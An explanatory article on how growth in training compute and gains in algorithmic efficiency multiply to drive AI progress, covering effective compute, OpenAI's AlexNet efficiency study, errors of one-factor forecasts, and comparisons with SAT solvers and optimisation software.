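# Compute and algorithmic efficiency as joint drivers of AI progress

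## Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by running the network on batches of examples and, after each batch, adjusting them slightly to reduce its errors. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, called compute. Since about 2012, developers have greatly increased the compute used to train their leading systems and have also found methods that achieve more with the same amount. Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little training compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute combines the amount of compute and the quality of the method in a single measure.

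Lists of what drives AI progress usually also include data, which seldom needs separate treatment here. Bigger training runs normally use more data, so the quantity of data rises with compute. Cleaner or better-chosen data lets a model reach the same performance with less compute, and most estimates count that as algorithmic efficiency. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, prefers the term "software progress", and it suspects that better data accounts for much of that progress.

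### Counting training compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition, subtraction or multiplication that a computer performs on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, which manufacturers use to rate the speed of their chips. In principle, training compute includes post-training, the stage after the main run on general data in which a model is refined, for example by reinforcement learning on tasks, but developers publish little about how much compute that stage takes.

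OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated training compute in two ways. The first counts the operations in training. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, went through 1.2 million images 90 times. Classifying one image took about 0.75 billion multiply-adds, each of which counts as two FLOP. Training on an image takes about three times as much compute as classifying it, because the error has to travel back through the network. The total is a little under 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The second method uses the hardware's speed and the training time. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, and if the chips achieved a third of their rated speed, the total is again about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Such close agreement is lucky, since OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

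The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a billion times as much as AlexNet's.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about 5× a year, a pace that would multiply it by roughly 3,000 by 2030. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the same rate for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. At 5× a year, training compute doubles every 5.2 months. This rate is an average over several years and can hide slower periods. Epoch AI also noted in its newsletter that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

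### Where the growth comes from

The hardware route to the count also shows what can make it grow:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed of each chip × length of the run × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their rated speed that the chips achieve during training. Epoch AI estimated that, among leading models from 2018 on, the number of chips grew 1.69× a year, the length of runs 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. Only 22 models had utilisation figures, which suggested growth of about 1.1× a year, and Epoch AI left utilisation out of the main analysis. The other three trends multiply to about 3.6× a year, less than the 4.17× that Epoch AI measured for training compute directly. Gaps in the data explain the shortfall, because the models with a known chip count are not always the ones with a known training time. Among models with all three figures, the product grew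 4.27× a year.

These factors multiply, so it is natural to compare them by log share, which is a factor's logarithm divided by the logarithm of the whole product. By this measure, extra chips accounted for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for about a quarter. Epoch AI did not count utilisation, which would have accounted for 7%.

Growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in FLOP per dollar, or hardware price-performance. Price-performance differs from chip speed because a chip can be twice as fast but also cost twice as much. Extra chips and longer runs count as spending, while better utilisation yields more completed operations for the same spending. According to Epoch AI, training costs are rising 3.5× a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49× a year since 2023. The product is 5.2×, close to the observed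 5×, but the trends cover different periods, so the match deserves little weight. Price-performance also moves in jumps. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

So most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending, and spending's share may be rising. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the amortised cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 90% interval reaching up to 2.9×. Amortised cost includes only each run's share of the hardware's working life. Either spending has grown faster since then, or part of the difference comes from the method. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, but these figures are less helpful because they cover all the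 companies' compute use, including serving customers.

One of these factors, training time, has grown about 1.4× a year for frontier language models since 2020. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep runs under about nine months, since a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. If training time then stopped growing and the other factors kept their pace, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

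The people who decide on training runs think in dollars, but a count of FLOP isolates the effect of better algorithms, whereas dollar cost also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud rental and higher utilisation. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an example from DawnBench, a public contest to train an image classifier to a set accuracy as cheaply as possible. In less than a year, the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The number of FLOP needed for that accuracy had fallen only about tenfold, and over four years.

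### The shifted curve

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error or performance to its training compute, size or data. For language models, the usual measure is the error in predicting the next word. This error falls as a power of compute over many orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by about the same proportion. Benchmark scores follow a less regular pattern, but a straight line is enough to illustrate how a scaling law works.

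In a hypothetical test, an old method scores 40 points with 10^24 FLOP of training compute and gains 10 points each time compute goes up tenfold. Its scores form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. A new method that reaches any given score with a quarter of the compute has a line with the same slope, further to the left.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score, old method | Score, new method |
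|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^23 | 34 | 40 |
| 10^24 | 40 | 46 |
| 4 × 10^24 | 46 | 52 |

The size of the leftward shift is the compute-equivalent gain, here 4. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) explains how to calculate it. Researchers train one model with the old method and another with the improvement, using the same compute C for each, and measure both models' performance. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method would need to match the improved model. The gain is C′/C. In the table, C is 10^24, the improved model scores 46, and the old method needs 4 × 10^24 to match it. Every run has to be compute-optimal, meaning that its model size and quantity of data make the best use of its compute. Otherwise, a badly planned baseline would exaggerate the gain.

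A compute-equivalent gain means little unless one knows which older method it is measured against. The choice of test matters just as much. Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to improvements that developers add after the main training run. One was the extra training on human examples and preferences that OpenAI used to produce its language model InstructGPT. This training gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions, but no gain on many standard language benchmarks. The figure therefore does not mean that InstructGPT was as capable overall as a model with 3,900 times the compute.

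The two lines also do not have to be parallel, so the gain can be scale-dependent, meaning that its size changes with the amount of training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore defines the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old method at compute C.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated reference method. A developer who trains with 10^24 FLOP using the new method in the table has 4 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute relative to the old method. The chips perform only 10^24 operations, but the old method would have needed 4 × 10^24 for the same result. Hernandez and Brown described the comparison in much the same way, as "scaling up" the methods of 2012 to reach the capabilities of 2018 with more compute, the larger models and extra data that go with it,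 and some tuning, but no cleverer ideas.

Training compute and effective compute can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5, as Bengio and colleagues note. But it does better on a range of benchmarks, including a set of PhD-level science questions, so its effective compute on those benchmarks was higher.

An efficiency gain reduces the compute needed to reach a given score and raises the score reached with a given amount of compute. In the table, the new method reaches a score of 40 with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^24, and with 10^24 FLOP it scores 46 instead of 40. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. They apply the terms to hardware as well as algorithms. Hardware price-performance determines how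 many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance those operations produce, so an improvement in either has both effects. Their example of the access effect is a classifier with 93% accuracy on the image collection ImageNet, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency affect small and rich laboratories differently. A small laboratory gains access to capabilities that only the richest could afford a few years earlier. The richest, if they have the same methods, can spend as much as before and get a better model, so they can stay ahead while their older capabilities spread. This holds only while there is room for improvement. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so almost all of any new efficiency gain on that task goes into lowering the cost.

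### Two studies at OpenAI

OpenAI measured training compute and algorithmic efficiency in separate studies, two years apart. The first, *AI and Compute* (Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, May 2018), tracked training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The compute used in the largest runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, whereas doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law for chips, would have given a 7-fold increase. Better chips contributed, but OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. In *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Hernandez explained that compute could grow so suddenly because many chips already existed for other uses, such as gaming,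 while a new researcher needs years to earn a PhD. The 2018 growth rate, roughly tenfold a year, is about twice the estimate used today, partly because Epoch AI excludes AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master from its trend. It does so because most of their compute went into simulating games and because those two models alone would change the trend.

In *AI and Efficiency*, which OpenAI published in 2020, Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much compute it took to reach a fixed level of performance as methods improved. Matching AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. They suggested adjusting compute from different years before comparing it, as one adjusts dollars for inflation. Unlike dollars, which lose value over time, a FLOP accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012. In the full paper, they also multiplied their efficiency trend by the compute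 trend from 2018 to estimate the growth of effective compute, a step they called more speculative than the rest of the work.

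## Why the two effects multiply and what a one-factor model gets wrong

Suppose a developer trains with five times as many operations as before and also adopts a method that gets as much from one operation as the old method got from three. The old method would need 15 times the original compute to match the result. More generally, if a training run performs C operations and each does the work of A operations under the old method, its effective compute is A × C, where A is the compute-equivalent gain over the old method.

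The extra compute alone raises effective compute from 1 unit to 5, and the better method alone raises it from 1 to 3. Together they raise it to 15 (5 × 3). Adding the separate gains of 4 and 2 to the original unit gives only 7. The other 8 units come from running the better method on the extra compute.

Although the two effects multiply, their logarithms add, because log(A × C) = log A + log C. Their exponential growth rates add too. If compute grows 5× a year, it doubles 2.3 times a year, and if efficiency grows 3× a year, it doubles 1.6 times. Effective compute then grows 15× a year, which is 3.9 doublings, or about one every three months.

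Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive the same rule for a measure of capability. Theirs is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR defines as the length of software task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. If the time horizon Y depends on effective compute through any smooth function, Y = F(AC), then

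growth rate of Y = s × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

where s is the percentage by which Y rises when compute rises by 1%. The same s applies to both terms, so a 1% gain in efficiency is worth exactly as much as 1% more compute. This assumes that A does not itself depend on the amount of compute, which is not true of every algorithmic improvement.

### The 7.5-million-fold estimate

Hernandez and Brown applied the product to the period from 2012 to 2018:

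300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

OpenAI estimates that training compute for the largest runs doubled 18.2 times over the period. The compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved 4.6 times, based on the most efficient image classifier of 2018. (The better-known 44-fold reduction came from a model published in 2019, after the period ended.) On a log scale, compute therefore accounts for about 80% of the combined growth and algorithmic efficiency for about 20%.

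Hernandez and Brown had good reason to call this estimate speculative. The 300,000 compares an image classifier with a system that plays Go, while the 25 comes from image classification alone. To justify using the first number, they limited the product to "capabilities of interest", meaning training runs close to the largest size seen in 2018. They could not do the same for the second, so they had to argue that progress on image classifiers was a fair or even a cautious guide to progress elsewhere. In translation, for instance, they found a 61-fold gain in three years. Using 61 instead of 25 would raise the product to about 18 million, but the log share of algorithms would only rise from 20% to 25%. The shares would also change little if the compute figure were three times too high or too low, with compute's share staying between 78% and 81%.

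A deeper difficulty is that the product refers to a model nobody built, a 2012 system scaled up without new ideas until it matched the systems of 2018. Hernandez and Brown first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge amount of compute. Nobody can observe that, and such a team might well have used the compute to find better methods, which would have mixed compute with algorithmic progress again. They considered approximating this with clever physicists and mathematicians who did not know modern methods and would attack the same problems without access to recent results, but the experiment would have cost too much.

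The scaled-up model at least keeps the two factors separate, but it can still produce absurd numbers, because some old methods would need an enormous amount of compute to reach a modern result. In such cases, Hernandez and Brown recommend studying the whole curve of performance against compute instead of quoting a single multiple.

### Leaving one factor out

A one-factor model forecasts AI progress from compute alone or algorithms alone. To see how far off it can be, suppose training compute grows 5× a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for frontier language models, and algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year. The 3× rate is only illustrative. Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5× a year, while Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

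The time to a given gain is the logarithm of that gain divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute, the three possible forecasts are:

| Forecast tracks | Growth per year | Years to a 1,000-fold gain | Shortfall after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 5× | 4.3 | 59,000-fold |
| Algorithms only | 3× | 6.3 | 9.8-million-fold |
| Both | 15× | 2.6 | none |

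A one-factor forecast falls short by the compounded growth of the factor it omits. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, a compute-only forecast is too low by a factor of 3 after one year, 243 after five, and about 59,000 after ten. An algorithms-only forecast is even further off at these rates because it omits compute, which grows faster.

The error looks smaller when measured in years. The compute-only forecast puts every threshold about 1.7 times as far away as it really is, so it predicts that developers will take almost 17 years to reach the effective compute they actually reach in ten. That error is tolerable for a threshold one year away, but hardly for one a decade away. The result also depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is less certain than the rate of compute growth. At Ho's 10× a year, the 1,000-fold gain takes 1.8 years instead of 2.6.

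In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hernandez called a model that includes only compute or only algorithms "kind of doomed". The interviewer, Arden Koehler, asked how he could treat the two effects as close in size when algorithmic efficiency had grown 25-fold and compute 300,000-fold. Hernandez replied that the 25 was a lower bound. He then made a weaker claim that he found easier to defend, which was that because the factors multiply, doubling either one has the same effect, however much the other has grown.

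Koehler asked whether anyone needed measurements to know that the factors multiply. Hernandez agreed, in effect, that the arithmetic was obvious, but the size of the algorithmic factor was not. If efficiency had only doubled over about five years, a forecaster could have treated it as minor. At that pace, leaving it out would put a forecast off by a factor of 4 over a decade.

### Why a one-factor trend can fit the past

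A one-factor model can fit past data well even when it produces errors this large. Suppose that a benchmark score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in effective compute. At the illustrative rates, the best score then rises by 11.8 points a year, 7.0 of them from compute and 4.8 from algorithms. A forecaster who plots the best scores against training compute alone will find a perfectly straight line. Its slope is 16.8 points per tenfold increase in compute, rather than the 10 that compute alone contributes, because it also includes the gains from algorithms.

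An algorithms-only trend fits just as well. Plotted against efficiency alone, the same scores make a straight line with a slope of about 25 points per tenfold gain. Both forecasts are right for as long as both factors keep their pace, and they go wrong in opposite ways when one factor stops:

| What happens next | Compute-only forecast (points a year) | Algorithms-only forecast (points a year) | Actual (points a year) |
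|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors keep their pace | 11.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Compute stops growing | 0 | 11.8 | 4.8 |
| Efficiency stops improving | 11.8 | 0 | 7.0 |

One way to find the true slope is to compare models that differ in compute but use the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues did this with two families of language models that come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, over about four orders of magnitude. After they corrected for sizes with an inefficient mix of parameters and data, s was about 0.45, which means that ten times the compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

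By contrast, OpenAI's time horizon and its compute for research and training grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, so ten times the compute went with a time horizon about ten times as long. If training took a steady share of that compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, then better algorithms account for the difference between this slope and the 0.45 within a model family. The 0.45 is a rough figure because it rests on only two model families and the lines level off somewhat at the top. Still, the slope over time is about twice the slope within a family, which is the kind of gap an omitted factor would produce.

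OpenAI used to train each whole-numbered GPT model with about 100 times the compute of the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5's main training run would have needed around 10^27 FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), an article on the AI news site Transformer. But GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to new post-training techniques for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. With these techniques, a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training match the performance of a run that would once have cost about $200 million. The saving varies by benchmark.

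Other leading models followed the same pattern as GPT-5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute. Growth of 5× a year would have multiplied it by 56 over that period, but that rate describes the models trained with the most compute, which were not always the best ones. More recently, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. McCandlish credited algorithms with much of the recent gain in capabilities, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026).

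Whitfill and colleagues offer a serious defence of forecasting from compute alone. In their model, algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, and experiments take compute. The growth rate of A therefore settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If total compute for research and training grows half as fast, algorithmic progress and growth in the time horizon also slow by half. The inflated slope is then the right one to use, because algorithmic progress, which the forecast omits, speeds up and slows down with compute growth. A trend fitted to calendar time becomes wrong as soon as compute growth slows. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues found that systems would reach a one-month time horizon four years later than under the simple trend. At 80% reliability instead of 50%, the delay was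 seven years.

Whether this defence works depends on what limits algorithmic progress. If researchers matter as well as experiments, compute and algorithmic efficiency can grow at different rates. When Whitfill and colleagues included research staff in the model, halving compute growth cut growth in the time horizon by about 45%, close to the full 50%. But they leave out the possibility that AI systems do enough of the research to speed up algorithmic progress without more compute, and they say their model would no longer hold if that happened.

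A forecast also depends on which compute it counts. The training compute of the best models barely grew, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on all research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A forecast based on the final training run would have missed the progress of those years, while one based on total research compute might have predicted some of it.

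### Moore's law and the price of compute

The comparison with Moore's law has led some readers in online forums to mistake the 44-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2019 for a total that already included the hardware gain. A doubling every two years would have made hardware about 11 times as cost-effective over those seven years, so these readers divided 44 by 11 and concluded that software had improved only 4-fold.

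The 44-fold gain from better algorithms is a reduction in the number of operations, which doesn't depend on the chip that runs them. Cheaper hardware lowers the price of each operation, so the two gains multiply. For example, a training run that cost $484 in 2012 would cost $11 with better algorithms alone, $44 with better hardware alone, and $1 with both. These figures are calculated from the two trends, not taken from records of what developers paid.

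The factor of 11 understates the growth in compute because it measures only the fall in price, and developers also spent more as the price fell. Compute in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, roughly 43,000 times as much as Moore's law alone would have given. It is therefore a second misunderstanding to conclude that algorithms have driven AI progress more than compute has just because 44 is more than 11.

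Compute per dollar grows much more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year and frontier training compute 5× a year. If those rates held for five years, a dollar would buy about 7 times as much compute, and the largest runs would use about 3,000 times as much. Algorithmic efficiency growing 3× a year would improve 243-fold over the same period, far more than compute per dollar but far less than the compute used in the largest runs.

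The appropriate comparison depends on whose progress one wants to explain. A university group with a fixed budget gets more compute only as prices fall, so at these rates algorithms would account for 73% of the growth in its effective compute, measured in logs. For a frontier company, whose budget also grows, the share is 41%.

### Which factor mattered more

In ordinary units, how the 7.5-million-fold increase divides between compute and algorithms depends on which is counted first. If compute grows first, it takes effective compute from 1 unit to 300,000, and the better algorithms then add another 7.2 million, or 96% of the total. If algorithms improve first, they add 24 units, and compute adds the rest, which is almost the entire total. Either order is arbitrary, since both factors were growing throughout.

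Log shares avoid this because a doubling counts the same whenever it happens. By that measure, compute contributed about four times as much as algorithms between 2012 and 2018. To match compute, algorithms would also have needed a 300,000-fold gain, 12,000 times the gain Hernandez and Brown measured. They still said they were uncertain which had contributed more, because they thought their method missed the largest algorithmic gains, the ones that make a capability possible for the first time.

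Which factor contributes more also depends on the period. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, 2024) concluded that compute scaling had been more important than algorithmic progress over the previous decade. At current growth rates, the answer depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If compute grows 5× a year, algorithms' share of the growth in effective compute, measured in logs, is 30% if efficiency grows 2× a year, 59% if it grows 10× and 71% if it grows 50×, so Ho's interval is too wide to determine which factor contributes more. Over a period when training compute hardly grows, nearly all of the growth in effective compute has to come from algorithms.

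If compute falls, the shares can no longer be read as parts of a whole. For example, if a new model uses half the compute of its predecessor and a method ten times as efficient, effective compute rises 5-fold, and the log shares are 143% for algorithms and minus 43% for compute. In such a case, it is better to report the two factors themselves.

The balance also varies between fields. Hernandez and Brown cite progress in mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation problem common in industry, where better software made solvers about 500,000 times as fast on the same hardware over some 20 years. Moore's law contributed a factor of about 1,500 over the same period, so algorithms account for 64% of the combined gain on a log scale. The head of a company that sells such software designed the benchmark, so this figure may overstate the contribution of algorithms.

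None of these shares shows what would have happened if one of the factors had not grown. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* cautions against reading them as causal contributions, since researchers might never have found the more efficient methods without the extra compute to experiment with. More efficient methods, in turn, allow researchers to run more experiments for the same money, as OpenAI pointed out in 2020. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, growth in compute drives all of the progress, including the progress in algorithms, yet with their estimates for OpenAI, algorithms' log share would still be a little over half.

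## Measuring algorithmic gains at a fixed level of performance

Compute is measured in FLOP, but improvements in methods have no natural unit. Researchers usually report them as higher scores, which are hard to compare. For example, a five-point gain in accuracy removes almost all errors when it starts from 94.99%, but fewer than half when it starts from 89%. A higher score may also come as much from a larger training run as from a better method. Hernandez and Brown avoided both problems by fixing the score and measuring how much compute each method needed to reach it. Computer scientists similarly compare sorting programs by how the number of steps grows with the length of the list.

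### The AlexNet experiment

The target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the level AlexNet reached by the end of its training. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. Hernandez and Brown took image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019, mostly from the example code of the PyTorch software library, and retrained them with the suggested settings and very little tuning. For each one they counted the epochs, or complete passes through the training images, that it needed to match AlexNet. The compute follows from a product:

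compute to reach the target = epochs × images per epoch × FLOP per image

Every model trained on the same 1.28 million images, so the number of images cancels in any comparison. AlexNet trained for 90 epochs, while EfficientNet-b0, published in 2019, needed 4 to match its performance, with about half as many operations per image. EfficientNet-b0 therefore used 44 times less compute, which is about five and a half doublings of efficiency in seven years. Hernandez and Brown give the doubling time as 16 months.

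These are the models that held the efficiency record at some point, with the total gain split into fewer epochs and cheaper epochs:

| Model | Year | Epochs to target | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
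| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet's 0.38 means that each epoch took 2.6 times as much compute as one of AlexNet's, but GoogLeNet needed so few epochs that it still used less compute overall. The ShuffleNets needed more epochs than GoogLeNet but used much less compute for each one. On a log scale, fewer epochs account for 82% of EfficientNet's gain but slightly less than half of ShuffleNet v2's. The total gain rises fairly steadily even though its source keeps changing.

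Newer models were not always more efficient at reaching this target. VGG-11, from 2014, needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, although its final accuracy was higher. The experiment measures gains in efficiency but not gains in accuracy beyond the target, which researchers at the time cared about more.

### How firm the figure of 44 is

AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy by epoch 62, and nearly a third of its training compute went to the last 0.3 percentage points. If its developers had stopped at epoch 62, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, even with the same later models.

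The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, had an even larger effect. Developers usually cut it tenfold about every 30 epochs, and many of the newer models passed the target at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, the models reached the target earlier. This often raised their measured efficiency by 2 to 4 times, equivalent to 16 to 32 months of progress at the rate the study found, even though their final accuracy hardly changed.

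Model size also affects measured efficiency. AlexNet was the right size for its own accuracy of 79%, but a model designed to reach 93% is larger than it needs to be for that target. Shrinking one such model, ResNet-50, made it 2.1 times as efficient at reaching 79%.

EfficientNet's developers obtained its result using one epoch of warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, instead of the usual five. Rounding also affects the estimate because the model needed so few epochs. If the developers checked accuracy only at the end of each epoch, the model may have passed the target at any point during the fourth, so the gain could be anywhere from 44-fold to 59-fold.

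These effects change the total gain a lot but the yearly rate much less. A 44-fold gain over seven years is 1.7× a year, and halving or doubling the total changes that rate only to 1.6× or 1.9×. The choice of performance target also seems to affect the rate little, at least for images. At ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9%, efficiency doubled every 17 months, or about 1.6× a year. This surprised Hernandez and Brown, who had expected the rate to depend heavily on the target.

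### Translation, Go and Dota

For other tasks, Hernandez and Brown did not retrain anything. They took estimates of the compute behind two published systems and worked out how far through its training the later one had matched the earlier one. In translation from English to French, the earlier system, Seq2Seq, used about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP. The Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, used 3.3 × 10^18 in its basic version and reached Seq2Seq's level about 20% of the way through:

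4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 61

They made the same kind of comparison for Go and the video game Dota 2. These are all the results, including the two for images:

| Task | Earlier system | Later system | Gain | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AlexNet level | AlexNet | EfficientNet | 44× | 7 years | 16 months |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 level | ResNet | EfficientNet | 10× | 4 years | 17 months |
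| Translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| Translation | GNMT | Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |

Doubling times are less reliable when measured over shorter periods. An error of a factor of two changes a one-year rate by a factor of two but hardly affects a rate measured over seven years. The Go and Dota figures also each come from a single research group that improved its own system, whereas the image and translation figures reflect a whole field. Some of the Dota saving came from a stable game rather than better methods. The game's makers changed its rules about every two weeks during the ten months of the original training, while the rerun trained only on the final version. OpenAI's own summary also gives the period as three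 months, which would lengthen the doubling time by half.

The translation evidence is stronger, but both of its figures end with the Transformer, so they measure one breakthrough from two starting points. Fits to many published language models suggest an intermediate rate. Ho found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months.

Hernandez and Brown expected similar rates only on tasks with heavy investment and widely recognised progress. They chose all of their tasks from that group. They thought the same techniques might bring only small gains elsewhere, for example in some kinds of reasoning.

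### Old programs on new machines

In older parts of computing, measuring progress is easier because researchers can run old and new programs on the same machine. The 500,000-fold gain in mixed-integer programming comes from such a test. Robert Bixby, the head of the solver company Gurobi, ran successive releases of two commercial solvers on 1,892 problems from industry and research. The solvers' speed doubled every 13 months. The test stopped any search after 30,000 seconds and recorded that time, which made the older solvers look faster than they were because they ran out of time more often. Even so, Hernandez and Brown knew of no faster progress in any related field, so the result is better read as an upper extreme than as a typical case.

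Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked for such evidence more widely, in logic problems, games, factoring, physics simulations, industrial optimisation and machine learning. She concluded that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as hardware. Chess programs, for example, had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and about half of that may have come from faster computers. (Elo is the rating system for chess players, and a lead of 200 points means winning about three-quarters of the points.)

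Chess also shows why it helps to hold the hardware fixed. The best rating on a Swedish list jumped in 2008, when the organisers moved to faster computers and a new version of the program Rybka took the lead at almost the same time. Nobody could tell from that list how much each change had contributed. On another list, which compared versions of Rybka on equal hardware, the leading version of 2006 scored about 200 points lower than a later one.

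Grace warned that her estimates were probably optimistic, because people tend to write about problems that are improving fast. Her data on SAT solvers illustrate this. These programs decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, a problem that arises in checking computer chip designs. They improved by 5 to 15% a year in regular competitions on fixed hardware, but much faster on problems that researchers picked afterwards to demonstrate progress.

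Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, staged a direct contest between the two kinds of progress. One team consisted of three modern solvers on a 1999 computer with a Pentium III processor, the other of three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 machine. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. On average, the solvers in each combination solved this many:

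| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old machine did slightly better than old software on the new machine. The two teams tie at 124 problems if a problem counts as solved when at least one solver in the team solves it.

New hardware alone adds 27 solved problems and new software alone adds 41, but together they add 138 (bottom right corner). This is expected if the two effects multiply, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the number of problems solved also depends on how many easy and hard ones the set contains. For the same reason, the counts can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain.

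Software and hardware were not fully independent either. Grasp, an old solver, gained almost nothing from 20 years of better hardware, solving 73 problems on the old machine and 76 on the new one, while siege, another old solver, went from 37 to 93. The winner of the 2019 SAT competition did worse on the old Pentium than two slightly less successful rivals. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern machines. Part of a new program's advantage can therefore come from the hardware its developers designed it for, even when all the programs being compared run on the same computer.

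Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, collected 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks to avoid relying on a few well-known successes. A family contains all the algorithms that find exact solutions to the same problem, and they measured progress by the number of steps needed in the worst case. Nearly half of the families had hardly improved. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because a new algorithm replaced one whose number of steps grew exponentially with the size of the problem.

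How the rest compared with hardware depended on the amount of data:

| Size of problem (items) | Median improvement per year | Families that beat hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

By this standard, the 72% annual gain that Hernandez and Brown found for image classification is well above what is typical. The comparison is loose, though, because training a neural network gives an approximate answer, and nobody has a formula for how many steps a given accuracy requires. Hernandez and Brown therefore had to measure the gain by experiment.

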